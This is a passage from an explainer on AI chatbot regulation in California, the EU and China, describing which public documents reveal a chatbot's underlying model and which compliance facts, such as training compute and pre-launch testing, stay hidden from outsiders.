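5. Look for documents about the chatbot itself. In California these include the self-harm protocol and, once S.B. 1119's duties begin, a child safety policy. In China, check the public list of services that have completed a filing.

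The model's name has to match at every step of the check. A safety framework shows that the developer has a process, but it doesn't show whether the developer applied it to the model on the free plan. Published safety documents also don't prove that a law applies, because a developer below every threshold can publish them voluntarily.

For users of Chatbot B, the hardest step is the first, which is learning that their messages go to A's developer. They can then read everything published about A's model, but all of it will be about the model without B's persona. Users of Chatbot C would normally find the original developer's data summary and C's own self-harm protocol. They would not find a California transparency report, because none is required.

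#### Signs that a chatbot has slipped through

A missing or mismatched document is a reason to ask the company a question. It is rarely proof that anybody has broken the law:

| Sign | Possible lawful explanation |
|---|---|
| The EU summary covers a sibling of the model but not the model itself | The developer built both on the same base model |
| The model has no EU summary | It went on the market before 2 August 2025, so its developer has until August 2027 |
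| The newest California report is older than the model now answering | The developer did not consider the update substantial |
| Estimates put the model well above 10^26, but its developer has no framework | The developer's revenue was $500 million or less, although it still owes a transparency report |
| A companion app never names its model | Its maker must say that it is AI, but neither S.B. 243 nor Article 50 requires the model's name |

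The second and fourth explanations are the easiest to check, because release dates are usually public and revenue sometimes is. The first and third depend on decisions inside the company. If a developer doesn't explain why it treated a large update as minor, an outsider can complain to the attorney general but can't demand the analysis behind the decision.

#### What an outsider cannot find out

An outsider usually can't get the exact training compute of a closed model. Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations to avoid the law. Ordinary estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, so an outsider couldn't tell a model trained with 9.5 x 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.05 x 10^26. Only the second would need a California transparency report, and if its developer published nothing, readers could easily mistake it for the first.

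Much of the evidence about testing is also private. The AI Office receives the developer's notification, safety report with sample test results, and replies to information requests. California receives the internal-use summaries and the incident reports. The White House has not published its framework, so outsiders can't check whether a chatbot's model has been through federal review unless the developer or the government announces it.

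A companion app maker's work before launch is the least visible part. S.B. 243 requires B's start-up to publish a protocol but not test results, and from July 2027 the start-up can keep its risk assessment for children private. A user could find the same protocol and the same documents about A's model whether the start-up had tested its companion for three months or not at all.
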